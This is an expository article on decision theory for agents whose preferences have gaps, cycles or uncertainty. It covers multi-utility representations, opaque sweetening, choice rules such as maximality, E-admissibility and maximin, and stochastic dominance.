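# Choice under uncertain, partial and non-transitive preferences

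## Gaps, cycles and uncertainty in preferences

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to fit with what the agent wants and believes. Under its orthodox version, expected utility theory, an agent who is unsure what an option will lead to should multiply each possible outcome's value to them by its probability, add up the results, and prefer the option with the highest total. This rule requires a ranking of outcomes that covers every pair and contains no cycles. Many people do not seem to have such a ranking. They may be torn between two careers, have to choose for a friend whose tastes they do not know, or prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Economists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about whether such preferences are defective and, if they are not, how someone who has them should choose when the results are uncertain.

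### From preferences to utilities

The usual starting point is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers x to y when she finds x at least as good as y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines the other notions in terms of this relation. The agent *prefers* x to y when she weakly prefers x to y but does not weakly prefer y to x. She is *indifferent* between them when she weakly prefers each to the other. Her preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, she weakly prefers at least one to the other. They are *transitive* if she weakly prefers x to z whenever she weakly prefers x to y and y to z.

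A *preorder* is a transitive relation in which every option is at least as good as itself. A complete preorder ranks all the options from worst to best, with ties allowed. For a finite set of options, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for assigning each option a number, its utility, so that preferred options always get higher numbers.

Utilities that record only the order of outcomes can't be meaningfully averaged. Suppose one option leads to outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, another leads to outcomes with utilities 0 and 5, and each option's two outcomes are equally likely. The first option has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second option's average to 5, so the second option now ranks higher. Ranking uncertain options requires utilities that also record how far apart the outcomes are.

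John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern obtained such utilities in 1944 from preferences among lotteries. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes that doesn't specify which events lead to which outcomes. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and we offer her a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and otherwise Amsterdam. We raise p until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at p = 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the scale could instead run from 1 to 5, and Bangkok would then be at 4, still three quarters of the way up.

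The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which this procedure works for every lottery at once. It assumes completeness and transitivity, now for preferences among lotteries, and adds two further conditions. One is continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. The other is Independence: the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when she still prefers it after someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. If her preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that is

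EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The converse of the theorem also holds, so an agent whose ranking of lotteries matches their expected utilities meets the four conditions, even if she doesn't calculate those utilities.

Giving Bangkok a single number requires complete preferences. A traveller with less settled tastes might clearly prefer Bangkok when p is below 0.6, clearly prefer the lottery when p is above 0.85, and have no answer in between, so no single number would fit her. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure such gaps using money instead of holidays. For a given lottery, they find the lowest sure sum above which a person always prefers the money and the highest sure sum below which she always prefers the lottery. The difference between the two sums is their measure of how incomplete her preferences are at that lottery.

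The theorem takes probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage started instead from what this report calls a *gamble*, which assigns an outcome to each state of the world. For example, strolling without an umbrella is a gamble that gives a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it does not. Savage derived both a utility function and the agent's own probabilities from preferences among gambles that obey his axioms. A gamble contains more information than a lottery. Winning ten dollars if a fair coin lands heads and winning ten dollars if it lands tails are different gambles but the same lottery. The extra information makes no difference to an agent with complete preferences who maximizes expected utility.

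### A gap, an unknown preference and a cycle

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe someone who could become a lawyer or a poet but not both. Law pays better and poetry would be more fulfilling. She has no precise rate at which she would trade pay for fulfilment, and she does not prefer either career. Adding one dollar to either salary does not change this. She has a *preferential gap* between the two careers, meaning that she prefers neither and they are not equally good to her. Preferences that are transitive but contain at least one such gap are *partial*, or incomplete. An agent with partial preferences can still rank many things. This person, for example, prefers either career with the extra dollar to the same career without it.

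Suppose a man is ordering dinner for his wife, who is running late and cannot be reached. She has a definite preference between the lamb and the trout, but he does not know which she prefers. Her preferences may satisfy every condition in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Such preferences are *uncertain*, meaning that they exist but the person who must choose does not know them for certain.

An outsider's record of someone's preferences can be incomplete even when the preferences themselves are complete. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, give an example with options scored on three criteria. An adviser knows only that a client prefers an option scoring (0, 0, 2) to one scoring (0, 4, 0), and he assumes that a criterion on which two options tie never affects how she compares them. He can infer that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0),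 but he can't infer how she compares (1, 1, 1) with (0, 2, 2), even though she may know which of those she prefers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes a car buyer whose preferences can form a *cycle*. He compares each pair of cars on whichever feature stands out: speed for one pair, safety for another, beauty for the last. He can end up preferring the second car to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. He ranks every pair, so his preferences are complete, but they are not transitive, and no assignment of utilities can match them.

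Shifting attention is not the only route to a cycle. Suppose a buyer always prefers the car that does better on at least two of the three features, and that the cars score as follows (the scores are Cailloux and Destercke's, the cars are not):

| | Speed | Safety | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second car | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Third car | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first car beats the second on speed and beauty, the second beats the third on speed and safety, and the third beats the first on safety and beauty. A more cautious buyer, who prefers one car to another only if it is at least as good on every feature and better on some, would have three gaps here instead of a cycle. *Non-transitive* preferences also include milder cases, in which someone prefers x to y and y to z but has no preference between x and z.

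### The small-improvement test

People say "I don't mind" both when they are indifferent and when they have a gap in their preferences. Adding a dollar to one option is a way to distinguish the two cases. Assume the graduate's preferences are transitive, and suppose she were indifferent between law and poetry. She prefers poetry with an extra dollar to plain poetry, and she finds plain poetry at least as good as law, so she must find poetry with the dollar at least as good as law. If she also found law at least as good as poetry with the dollar, she would have to find plain poetry at least as good as poetry with the dollar, which contradicts her preference for the dollar. She must therefore prefer poetry with the dollar to law, and the same would hold for any other improvement, however small. The graduate does not have this preference, so she was not indifferent.

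Philosophers usually call this reasoning the small-improvement argument, a name Ruth Chang gave it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Savage hinted at the possibility in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version for preferences in 1958, crediting it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later made the case about value, using a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The argument applies whether the stakes are low or high. Bales, Cohen and Handfield's *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* describes someone torn between a picnic and bowling who learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. She would rather not pay the extra, but she does not feel bound to go bowling. The paper also describes someone who can rescue only one parent, the mother from a flood or the father from an avalanche, and then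 remembers that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. Saving the father now comes with a small benefit, but it would be strange to think that this settles whom to save.

Ignorance is harder to rule out. Perhaps the graduate does prefer one of the careers, or would if she saw them clearly, and the dollar doesn't move her because it is tiny compared with what she doesn't know. Some philosophers explain all apparent gaps this way. But consider an agent who is unsure of her own preference and treats it like any other unknown fact, assigning a probability and a strength to each preference she might have. If the two careers have equal expected value, the dollar makes her prefer the one it is added to. If they don't, she already prefers one career on the evidence she has. Either way, she differs from the graduate, who has no preference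 before or after the dollar is added.

A second difference is that information can resolve ignorance of a preference, but not a gap. The husband's difficulty ends when his wife arrives. An agent with a gap, by contrast, would already know everything relevant about both careers and about herself, and the extra dollar still wouldn't settle her preference. Derek Parfit said of the corresponding imprecision in value that it is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". This test shows what a gap would be, but not whether anyone ever has one. An opponent can still insist that in real life every apparent gap is a preference that the person has failed to notice.

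### Doubts about completeness, and where gaps come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern allowed, in a remark that Karni and Vierø use as an epigraph, that it might be more realistic to let a person be unable to say either which of two things she prefers or that they are equally desirable. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory parallel to theirs that does not assume completeness. Aumann wrote that among the axioms of utility theory, "the completeness axiom is perhaps the most questionable". He granted that other axioms are also inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an account of how a rational person's preferences ought to be.

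How far the doubt about completeness reaches depends on what a preference is. Many economists have identified preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. On that view preferences are automatically complete, because a person facing two options must end up with one of them, so the small-improvement test has no gaps to detect. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and a person may have to choose without having formed such a judgment. The graduate will enrol somewhere, but that does not show that she preferred it. Richard Jeffrey's influential compromise was to allow gaps in rational preferences, provided they could be filled without violating any of the other conditions.

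The usual explanation of gaps is that people care about several things that share no common measure. Karni and Vierø give the example of a patient choosing between a treatment that should add 20 years of life at 70 per cent quality and one that should add 15 years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 against 13.5, so a patient who accepts that exchange rate prefers the first treatment, but many patients would find no rate obviously right. Someone who cares about both pay and fulfilment may know exactly how much of one makes up for the other, so having several values does not by itself produce a gap. A person can also believe that two careers are incommensurable in value and still prefer one. For this reason Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, treats what he calls ambivalence as a state of mind distinct from any belief about how valuable the careers are.

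Another explanation appeals to indeterminacy. Some people are clearly bald and some clearly are not, but for those in between it may be neither true nor false that they are bald, even after an exact count of their hairs. "Better than" may also have borderline cases. If the comparison between poetry and law is one of them, a dollar won't settle it, just as one hair won't settle whether someone is bald. John Broome and others use this idea to explain incommensurability away. On their view, it is unsettled whether the first career is better, the second is better, or the two are equal, but none of these is false. An agent whose wants are unsettled in this way still prefers neither career, and the dollar still makes no difference to her, so she faces much the same problem when choosing.

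Gaps also arise when people decide together. Suppose a couple jointly prefers one house to another only if both partners find it at least as good and at least one prefers it. If each partner's preferences are complete and transitive, their joint preferences will also be transitive, but will have a gap wherever the partners prefer different houses. A slightly lower rent will seldom close that gap. Cailloux and Destercke describe formal methods that produce gaps in this way for a single person, by combining two points of view and leaving a pair of options unranked where the two strongly disagree.

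Bales and colleagues add that gaps can come from limited computation as well as from conflict. A person can perform only finitely many computations in a lifetime, but completeness requires coherent preferences over the infinitely many possible outcomes of her actions. They do not expect this to persuade defenders of the orthodox theory, who can reply that an ideal may be unattainable and still be the ideal. The argument does give a reason to expect gaps even in someone who cares about only one thing.

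### Opaque sweetening

If an agent knew the result of every option, gaps in her preferences would cause limited trouble, though more when choices are repeated. She could reject any option to which she prefers another, and pick freely among the rest. Uncertainty creates a harder problem, which Hare (2010) posed in *Take the sugar* with four outcomes. An agent has no preference between A and B. She prefers A+, a slightly improved A, to A, and she prefers B+, a slightly improved B, to B. But the improvements are too small to give her a preference between A and B+, or between A+ and B.

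Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and she must choose between two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | A | B |
| Sweetened gamble | B+ | A+ |

In Doody's version, one closed box contains a voucher for a skiing holiday in the Alps and another contains a voucher for a beach holiday. A coin toss has already determined which voucher is in which box. The chooser also gets $20 if she picks the larger box. She has a preference gap between the holidays, meaning that she prefers neither to the other and adding $20 to either one would not change that. The question is whether she must take the larger box.

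It is natural to think she must prefer the sweetened gamble. The plain gamble gives her an even chance of A or B, while the sweetened gamble gives her an even chance of A+ or B+, so it offers a better version of each prize with the same probability. Another argument uses a third gamble, which gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails. This gamble beats the plain one however the coin lands, since she prefers A+ to A and B+ to B. It differs from the sweetened gamble only in which side of a fair coin brings which prize, and she does not care about that. So she should prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one as well.

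But she can also consider each side of the coin separately. If it lands heads, the sweetened gamble gives her B+ instead of A, and she does not prefer B+ to A. If it lands tails, it gives her A+ instead of B, and she does not prefer A+ to B. So she knows before the toss that, however the coin lands, the sweetened gamble will not give her anything she prefers to what the plain gamble would have given her. It is hard to see how rationality could then require her to prefer the sweetened gamble.

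Complete preferences never produce this clash. If an agent without gaps does not prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome in any state, she finds the plain gamble's outcome at least as good in every state, so the plain gamble's chances cannot be worse. The clash is also no problem for an expected-utility maximizer who has a preference between A and B but does not know which she prefers. Suppose A is worth 10 to her and B 4, or the reverse, and each sweetening adds 1. If A is better, the sweetened gamble has an expected utility of (5 + 11)/2 = 8 and the plain gamble (10 + 4)/2 = 7. The figures are the same if B is better. In either case she loses on one side of the coin and gains more on the other, so she can take the sweetened gamble without finding out which she prefers.

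If her preferences have a gap, neither assignment of numbers is correct, so she cannot point to a loss on heads that a larger gain on tails outweighs. Hare leans towards taking the sweetened gamble, whereas Bales and colleagues hold that she may take either.

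## Requiring agreement among many utility functions

Economists who give up completeness usually try to keep the rest of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. They replace the agent's single utility function with a set of functions and apply the *unanimity rule*, under which she prefers one lottery to another only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set and higher on some. The functions are called *admissible* because together they represent her preferences, and none of them is the true one. If the first lottery has higher expected utility on one function and the second has higher expected utility on another, she has a preferential gap.

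Hare's coin toss is an easy case for this rule. On any admissible function u, the plain gamble has an expected utility of (u(A) + u(B))/2 and the sweetened gamble has (u(A+) + u(B+))/2. The agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, so every admissible function gives each sweetened prize at least as much utility as its plain version, and at least one gives A+ more than A. She must therefore prefer the sweetened gamble, however much the functions differ on A and B.

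She can reach the same verdict without any utility functions, using Independence and transitivity. By Independence, since she prefers A+ to A, she should prefer an even chance of A+ or B to an even chance of A or B, and since she prefers B+ to B, she should prefer an even chance of A+ or B+ to an even chance of A+ or B. By transitivity, she should then prefer an even chance of A+ or B+ to an even chance of A or B. An agent who wants to refuse the sweetened gamble has to reject Independence or transitivity, or deny that she should rank gambles by the lotteries they produce.

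### A set of functions for the undecided traveller

The traveller with unsettled tastes had no preference between Bangkok and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam when the chance of Cardiff was between 0.6 and 0.85. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok's utility takes every value from 0.6 to 0.85 across her admissible utility functions.

This set of functions also determines her preferences between options she has never compared. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of Bangkok and a 10 per cent chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility between 0.54 and 0.765, depending on the function. An even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.5 on every function, so she prefers the Bangkok gamble. If the chance of Bangkok falls to 80 per cent, the gamble's expected utility ranges from 0.48 to 0.68. She then has a gap, because some functions put the gamble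 below 0.5 and others put it above.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern suspected that a theory without completeness would need "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not work it out. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the standard theorem of this kind. A 2002 draft of their paper gives these conditions:

- The agent's weak preferences among lotteries form a preorder, which may have gaps.
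- Independence holds for weak preference, but only in one direction: mixing in a common third lottery never overturns a weak preference.
- Continuity holds in a fairly strong form. Suppose one sequence of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second. Then p is at least as good as q.

The outcomes must also form a compact metric space. Any finite set of outcomes qualifies, and so does the range of all sums of money from 0 to 1,000 dollars. Given such a space, the agent's preferences meet the three conditions if and only if there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

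p is at least as good as q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every u in U.

Continuity rules out some preferences that people could plausibly have. For example, someone might be willing to give up 1,000 dollars for any increase in her chance of survival, however small. She would keep accepting this trade as the increase shrank towards zero, so continuity would require her to find losing the money for nothing at least as good as keeping it.

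### Why Independence leads to a set of utilities

The proof is geometric. A lottery over the three cities is a list of three probabilities, and subtracting one list from another gives an arrow showing how each probability changes. Replacing a sure trip to Bangkok with an 85 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 15 per cent chance of Amsterdam lowers Bangkok's probability by 1, raises Cardiff's by 0.85 and raises Amsterdam's by 0.15.

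Given Independence, the agent's preference between two lotteries depends only on the arrow from one to the other. Suppose r is at least as good as s, and the move from q to p changes the probabilities in the same way as the move from s to r. An even mixture of p and s is then the same lottery as an even mixture of q and r. By Independence, that lottery is at least as good as an even mixture of q and s. Removing the common s shows that p is at least as good as q. This last step also requires continuity, because the axiom as stated only allows the agent to add a common part. Uneven mixtures extend the argument to arrows that point the same way but differ in length.

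The sum of two improving arrows is also an improving arrow. If p is at least as good as q and r is at least as good as s, then an even mixture of p and r is at least as good as an even mixture of q and r, which is at least as good as an even mixture of q and s. The arrow from the last mixture to the first is half the sum of the two original arrows. The improving arrows therefore form a *convex cone*, a set that contains every stretched or shrunken copy of its members and every sum of them.

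For the traveller the cone is a wedge. One edge is the arrow from a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff to a sure trip to Bangkok, and the other is the arrow from Bangkok to an 85 per cent chance of Cardiff. Reversing an arrow inside the wedge gives a change for the worse. Arrows outside both the wedge and its mirror image are the gaps in her preferences. If her preferences were complete, the wedge would widen to half the plane.

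The last step derives utilities from the cone. Continuity guarantees that the cone includes its own edges, so for any arrow outside it, a standard theorem supplies a flat surface through the origin with the cone on one side and the arrow on the other. Specifying that surface assigns a number to each outcome. If we multiply each change in probability by its outcome's number and add the results, the total is zero or more for every arrow in the cone and negative for the arrow outside. Those numbers are a utility function. So whenever the agent does not find p at least as good as q, some utility function agrees with all her preferences and still gives p the lower expected utility. The set U contains every function that agrees with her preferences.

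Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. The traveller needs only two functions, with Bangkok at 0.6 and at 0.85, because whenever both rank two options the same way, so does every weighted average of them. Dubra and colleagues show that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone, after we include all the constant functions in each set. Her preferences therefore don't attach weights to the functions or make 0.7 a better guess at Bangkok's utility than 0.8.

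Aumann had looked instead for a single function that gives a higher expected utility to whatever the agent prefers. Assigning Bangkok a utility of 0.7 would do this for the traveller. It would also rank Bangkok above a 65 per cent chance of Cardiff, although she has no preference between them, and nobody could work out the gap in her preferences from the number 0.7. Such functions are still useful because maximising one always leads to an *unbeaten* lottery, meaning that she prefers no other available lottery to it. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, proved that one can choose the representing set so that every function in it has Aumann's property.

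The later paper *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) covers lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes under several continuity conditions, and also represents preferences that satisfy Independence but not transitivity. The traveller had no exact exchange rate between cities, but the main theorem's representation still gives her two exact boundaries in place of one exact rate. It therefore fits someone whose gap has vague boundaries only approximately.

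### Gaps in belief

An agent may know exactly how much she values each outcome but have no precise probabilities for them. Truman Bewley's 1986 model of Knightian uncertainty gives her one utility function and a set of probability distributions. She prefers one gamble to another when it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

Suppose she thinks that the probability of a drought lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. By taking a bet, she would gain 10 units of utility if there is a drought and lose 6 if there is not. The bet's expected utility is −1.2 if the probability is 0.3 and 2 if it is 0.5, so she prefers neither taking the bet nor declining it. Adding 1 unit to both results changes these figures to −0.2 and 3, and she still prefers neither. So there is a gap between the two options by the small-improvement test, even though she can compare any two outcomes. Bewley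 proposed that the agent choose by inertia, keeping her current plan unless she prefers an alternative.

According to Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, preferences are indeterminate exactly when the agent's confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. In the drought example, she might be content to use 0.4 as her probability when the units are pennies. The bet is then worth 0.4 and she takes it. If her farm depends on the result, she may rely only on the claim that the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and her preference is again indeterminate.

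When beliefs and tastes are both incomplete, the natural generalisation is a set of pairs, each containing one probability distribution and one utility function. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane gave axioms for such sets in 1995, but the geometry is no longer as simple. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) explains the problem using one of their examples. It has two states and three outcomes: a worst outcome with utility 0, a best outcome with utility 1, and one in between. The first pair gives state 1 a probability of 0.1 and the middle outcome a utility of 0.1. The second pair gives them 0.3 and 0.4 respectively.

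Averaging the expected-utility calculations of the two pairs is equivalent to giving state 1 a probability of 0.2 and valuing the middle outcome at 0.325 in state 1 but at about 0.231 in state 2. No single probability distribution paired with a fixed utility function gives the same result. The set of pairs is therefore not convex, so the separating-surface argument does not apply directly.

In Anscombe and Aumann's standard framework, the state-independence axiom keeps the value of outcomes fixed across states. If an agent finds one lottery at least as good as another given an event to which she assigns some positive minimum probability, she must also find it at least as good given any other event. Nau shows that this axiom is much weaker when preferences have gaps, because the agent may have few conditional preferences to which it applies. In one of his examples, the usual axioms establish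 only that a gamble is worth at least 0.5, although every probability–utility pair that agrees with the agent's preferences values it at 0.564 or more. Dropping completeness and leaving the other axioms alone therefore does not guarantee that the agent prefers one option to another whenever all those pairs do. Nau responds by strengthening the state-independence axiom. Seidenfeld suggested instead that whenever a preference would break the axioms, we infer that the agent has the opposite one.

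Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, provide two further sets of axioms that allow gaps in both beliefs and tastes. According to a working-paper version of their results, Bewley's model and the model with precise beliefs and several utilities are special cases. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, show that, given Independence and continuity, a partial form of completeness is the condition under which an agent fits one of these two special cases. An agent who meets it is undecided in her beliefs or in her tastes, but not in both.

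### Three ways to choose from an unranked menu

With complete preferences and a finite menu, some option is always at least as good as every other. With gaps the agent may find only unbeaten options, and several of them. Take three options and two admissible utility functions:

| Option | Score on first function | Score on second function |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 4 |
| c | 1.5 | 1.5 |

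The two functions disagree about every pair, so the unanimity rule doesn't rank any of the options, but the agent still has to choose. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, review three rules first developed for sets of probabilities and extend the ideas to sets of utilities.

*Maximality* permits any unbeaten option, so the agent may choose a, b or c.

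Isaac Levi's *E-admissibility* permits an option only if it is best on at least one admissible function, counting weighted averages of the functions as admissible too. If the first function has weight w and the second 1 − w, option a scores 4w and option b scores 4(1 − w), so at least one of them scores 2 or more. Option c always scores 1.5, so it is never best and the agent may not choose it.

Under *maximin over a set*, the agent chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 0, 0 and 1.5, so she must choose c, the only option that E-admissibility forbids.

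The first two rules differ because maximality compares options in pairs. Option c does better than a on the second function and better than b on the first, so maximality permits it. E-admissibility requires a single weighting on which c does at least as well as both. If b were not on the menu, c would be best whenever w is below 0.375, and the agent could choose it. So E-admissibility can exclude an option that is permissible against each rival separately, and the agent's pairwise preferences alone do not determine what she may choose.

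Maximin always gives an answer, but for sets of utility functions the answer can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Adding 5 to every score on the second function, which only moves its zero point, makes the lowest scores 4 for a, 0 for b and 1.5 for c, so the rule now selects a. Bewley's agent doesn't have this problem, because she has only one utility scale. Maximin also breaks Independence. In the original table, a and b tie because each has a lowest score of 0. Mixing each evenly with b turns a into a lottery that scores 2 on both functions and leaves b unchanged, so maximin now prefers the lottery to b.

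An agent who can toss a fair coin to choose between a and b has an option that scores (2, 2), which beats c on both utility functions. When this option is available, all three rules exclude c. Maximality and E-admissibility then agree, since each permits a, b and any mixture of the two. Critics of the unanimity rule object that the agent prefers neither a nor b to c, and so should not prefer a coin toss between a and b to c.

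How much depends on the choice rule is clearer in an example from Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*. An investor knows what each of five stocks would pay in three economic scenarios, but knows nothing about how likely the scenarios are:

| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 37 | 25 | 23 |
| Second | 49 | 70 | 2 |
| Third | 4 | 96 | 1 |
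| Fourth | 22 | 76 | 25 |
| Fifth | 35 | 20 | 23 |

The fifth stock never does better than the first and sometimes does worse, so she can discard it. Each of the other four is best under some familiar rule. The first has the best worst case, the third has the highest possible payoff, and the fourth has the highest simple average. The second has the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the stock that turns out best.

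Adding a sixth stock that pays 0, 100 and 0 changes the choice under the rule of minimising maximum regret. The fourth stock now has the smallest maximum regret, although the payoffs of the original stocks have not changed. An investor who relies only on unanimity discards one of the original five stocks and needs another reason to choose among the remaining four.

### Rankings of outcomes and of differences

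Applying the unanimity rule requires a set of admissible utility functions, and few people could write theirs down. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin start from judgments that people can make more easily. Their *preference system* consists of a ranking of outcomes and a ranking of exchanges, either of which may be incomplete. The ranking of exchanges records, for example, that swapping b for a is at least as desirable as swapping d for c. An interviewer can ask for these judgments directly. The admissible utility functions are all those that respect both rankings.

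The two parts can conflict. For example, nobody can consistently prefer c to a and also judge the step from b up to a to be at least as large as the step from b up to c. For finitely many outcomes, a computer can check for conflicts by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. It searches for utilities between 0 and 1 that respect every judgment, and maximises the smallest difference in utility required by any strict judgment. The system is consistent exactly when that difference can be greater than zero.

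A small example shows how much a single judgment about differences can add. An agent ranks four outcomes as best, good, fair and poor, and judges the step from fair to best to be larger than the step from poor to good. She has a choice between two gambles, and knows only that the first state is no more likely than the second:

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Poor | Best |
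| Second gamble | Good | Fair |

If she takes the first gamble instead of the second, she loses the smaller step in the first state and gains the larger step in a state that is at least as likely. The first gamble therefore has the higher expected utility for every admissible utility function and probability. An agent who looked only at the worst possible outcome would still choose the second gamble, because fair is better than poor. Maximising the lowest *expected utility* avoids this mistake. With poor at 0 and best at 1, the first gamble is always worth at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5.

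Fixing the ends of the scale this way gives maximin a common measure by stipulation. Jansen and colleagues also add a threshold for the smallest difference in utility that the agent can notice. Raising the threshold shrinks the set of utility functions and narrows each option's range of expected utilities. An adviser can raise it until the chosen rule ranks one option above another, then ask the agent whether she is willing to ignore differences below the threshold. If she isn't, the adviser leaves them unranked.

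The framework also allows weaker standards than unanimity. For example, an option could rank above another if it does at least as well on at least one admissible function and at least one admissible probability, or on every function but only at least one probability. Jansen and colleagues define six relations of this kind. Only the one that requires agreement on all functions and all probabilities is transitive in general.

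### The case for unanimity

The unanimity rule's best feature is that it never invents a comparison. An adviser who books the traveller's holiday with Bangkok fixed at 0.7 will turn down a 65 per cent chance of Cardiff on the strength of a preference that she doesn't have. Under the unanimity rule the adviser acts only on preferences that she has stated or that follow from them by Independence, transitivity and continuity. (Agents with gaps in both beliefs and tastes may need Nau's stronger axiom too.)

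Those axioms seem no less reasonable for someone with gaps in her preferences. Suppose the graduate prefers law with an extra dollar to plain law, and a fair coin will decide whether she gets her choice between these two or has to become a poet. Choosing the extra dollar gets her what she prefers if she goes into law and makes no difference if she becomes a poet. This reason for choosing it does not depend on how she ranks poetry against law, so the lack of a ranking gives her no reason to abandon Independence.

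The rule is also easy to apply. When there are finitely many outcomes, states and stated judgments, linear programs can test whether one option is at least as good as another on every admissible utility function. The same mathematics applies to groups, such as the couple choosing a house, with one utility function for each member.

Because the rule is so cautious, it may rank very few lotteries. Suppose the traveller's range for Bangkok ran from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of from 0.6 to 0.85. A 90 per cent chance of Bangkok would then be worth between 0.09 and 0.81, and she could no longer rank it against an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. The wider the range, the fewer lotteries she can compare. If she can rank outcomes but can say nothing about the differences between them, every utility function that respects her ranking is admissible. Jansen and colleagues note that, with precise probabilities,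 unanimity then reduces to first-order stochastic dominance, which compares lotteries only by their chances of reaching outcomes at least as good as a given one.

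## Ranking lotteries by the chances of their outcomes

Suppose someone can win a scooter by drawing a card from a shuffled deck. One ticket wins on any red card, and another wins only on a diamond. The red ticket does at least as well as the diamond ticket whichever card she draws, so she has no reason to choose the diamond ticket. Now suppose the alternative wins only on a club. The red ticket no longer does at least as well on every card, because if she draws a club, it loses and the other ticket wins. But a club is exactly as likely as a diamond, and nearly everyone would still choose the red ticket.

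Russell uses this example in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* to separate two principles. According to dominance, a gamble that is certain to turn out at least as well as another is at least as good. According to the principle he calls Stochasticism, two gambles are equally good if they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, even if those outcomes occur in different states. The red ticket is at least as good as the diamond ticket by dominance, and the diamond ticket is exactly as good as the club ticket by Stochasticism. So the red ticket is at least as good as the club ticket.

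If Stochasticism is true, an agent can ignore the states and compare lotteries directly. Under the usual rule, *Stochastic Dominance*, she should prefer one lottery to another if, for every outcome x, the first gives her at least as high a chance of something at least as good as x, and for some x a higher chance. The rule needs only a ranking of outcomes, not utilities, so it looks well suited to an agent with gaps in her preferences.

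In Hare's coin toss, both gambles give the agent a one-half chance of something at least as good as A and a one-half chance of something at least as good as B. Only the sweetened gamble gives her any chance of A+ or B+, so Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer it.

### Prospectism

Hare reaches the same verdict from a more general rule he calls *prospectism*, which evaluates an option by its probability distribution over outcomes (its prospects). The agent considers every *completion* of her preferences, meaning every coherent way of filling the gaps while keeping the preferences she already has. She may choose an option if it has the highest expected utility, or ties for the highest, on at least one completion.

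Prospectism excludes the plain gamble for the same reason that the unanimity rule ranks it lower. Every completion of her preferences ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, so the plain gamble is never best. Doody notes in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* that Isaac Levi, Amartya Sen and most economists who write about incomplete preferences hold views of the same general kind, and that all of these views favour the sweetened gamble.

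They differ in some cases, because a list of completions can contain more information than the partial preferences it completes. In Doody's example, someone who cares about health and taste is choosing a dessert. Apple pie is the tastiest and least healthy, and blueberries are the healthiest and least tasty. Cantaloupe cake is only slightly tastier than the blueberries and only slightly healthier than the pie. She has no preference between any two of them, so some completions of her ranking put the cake first. But she may think that no reasonable weighting of health against taste would put it first. A theory that starts from the weightings she thinks reasonable can therefore rule out choosing the cake, while one that uses every completion of her ranking cannot.

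Prospectism has critics even among people who accept that preferences can have gaps. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, objects that it permits a series of choices that leaves the agent worse off. The more immediate objection is that the rule ignores states.

### Why the states might not matter

The case for allowing the plain gamble depends on comparing what each option would give the agent if the coin lands heads, and then what each would give her if it lands tails. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues that she should compare the lotteries instead, even if she cannot rank all their outcomes.

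Part of his argument is that occurring in the same state isn't enough to make two outcomes the right ones to compare. For example, whether a student passes or fails an exam, she would rather do so without revising. It doesn't follow that she shouldn't revise, because revising makes her more likely to pass.

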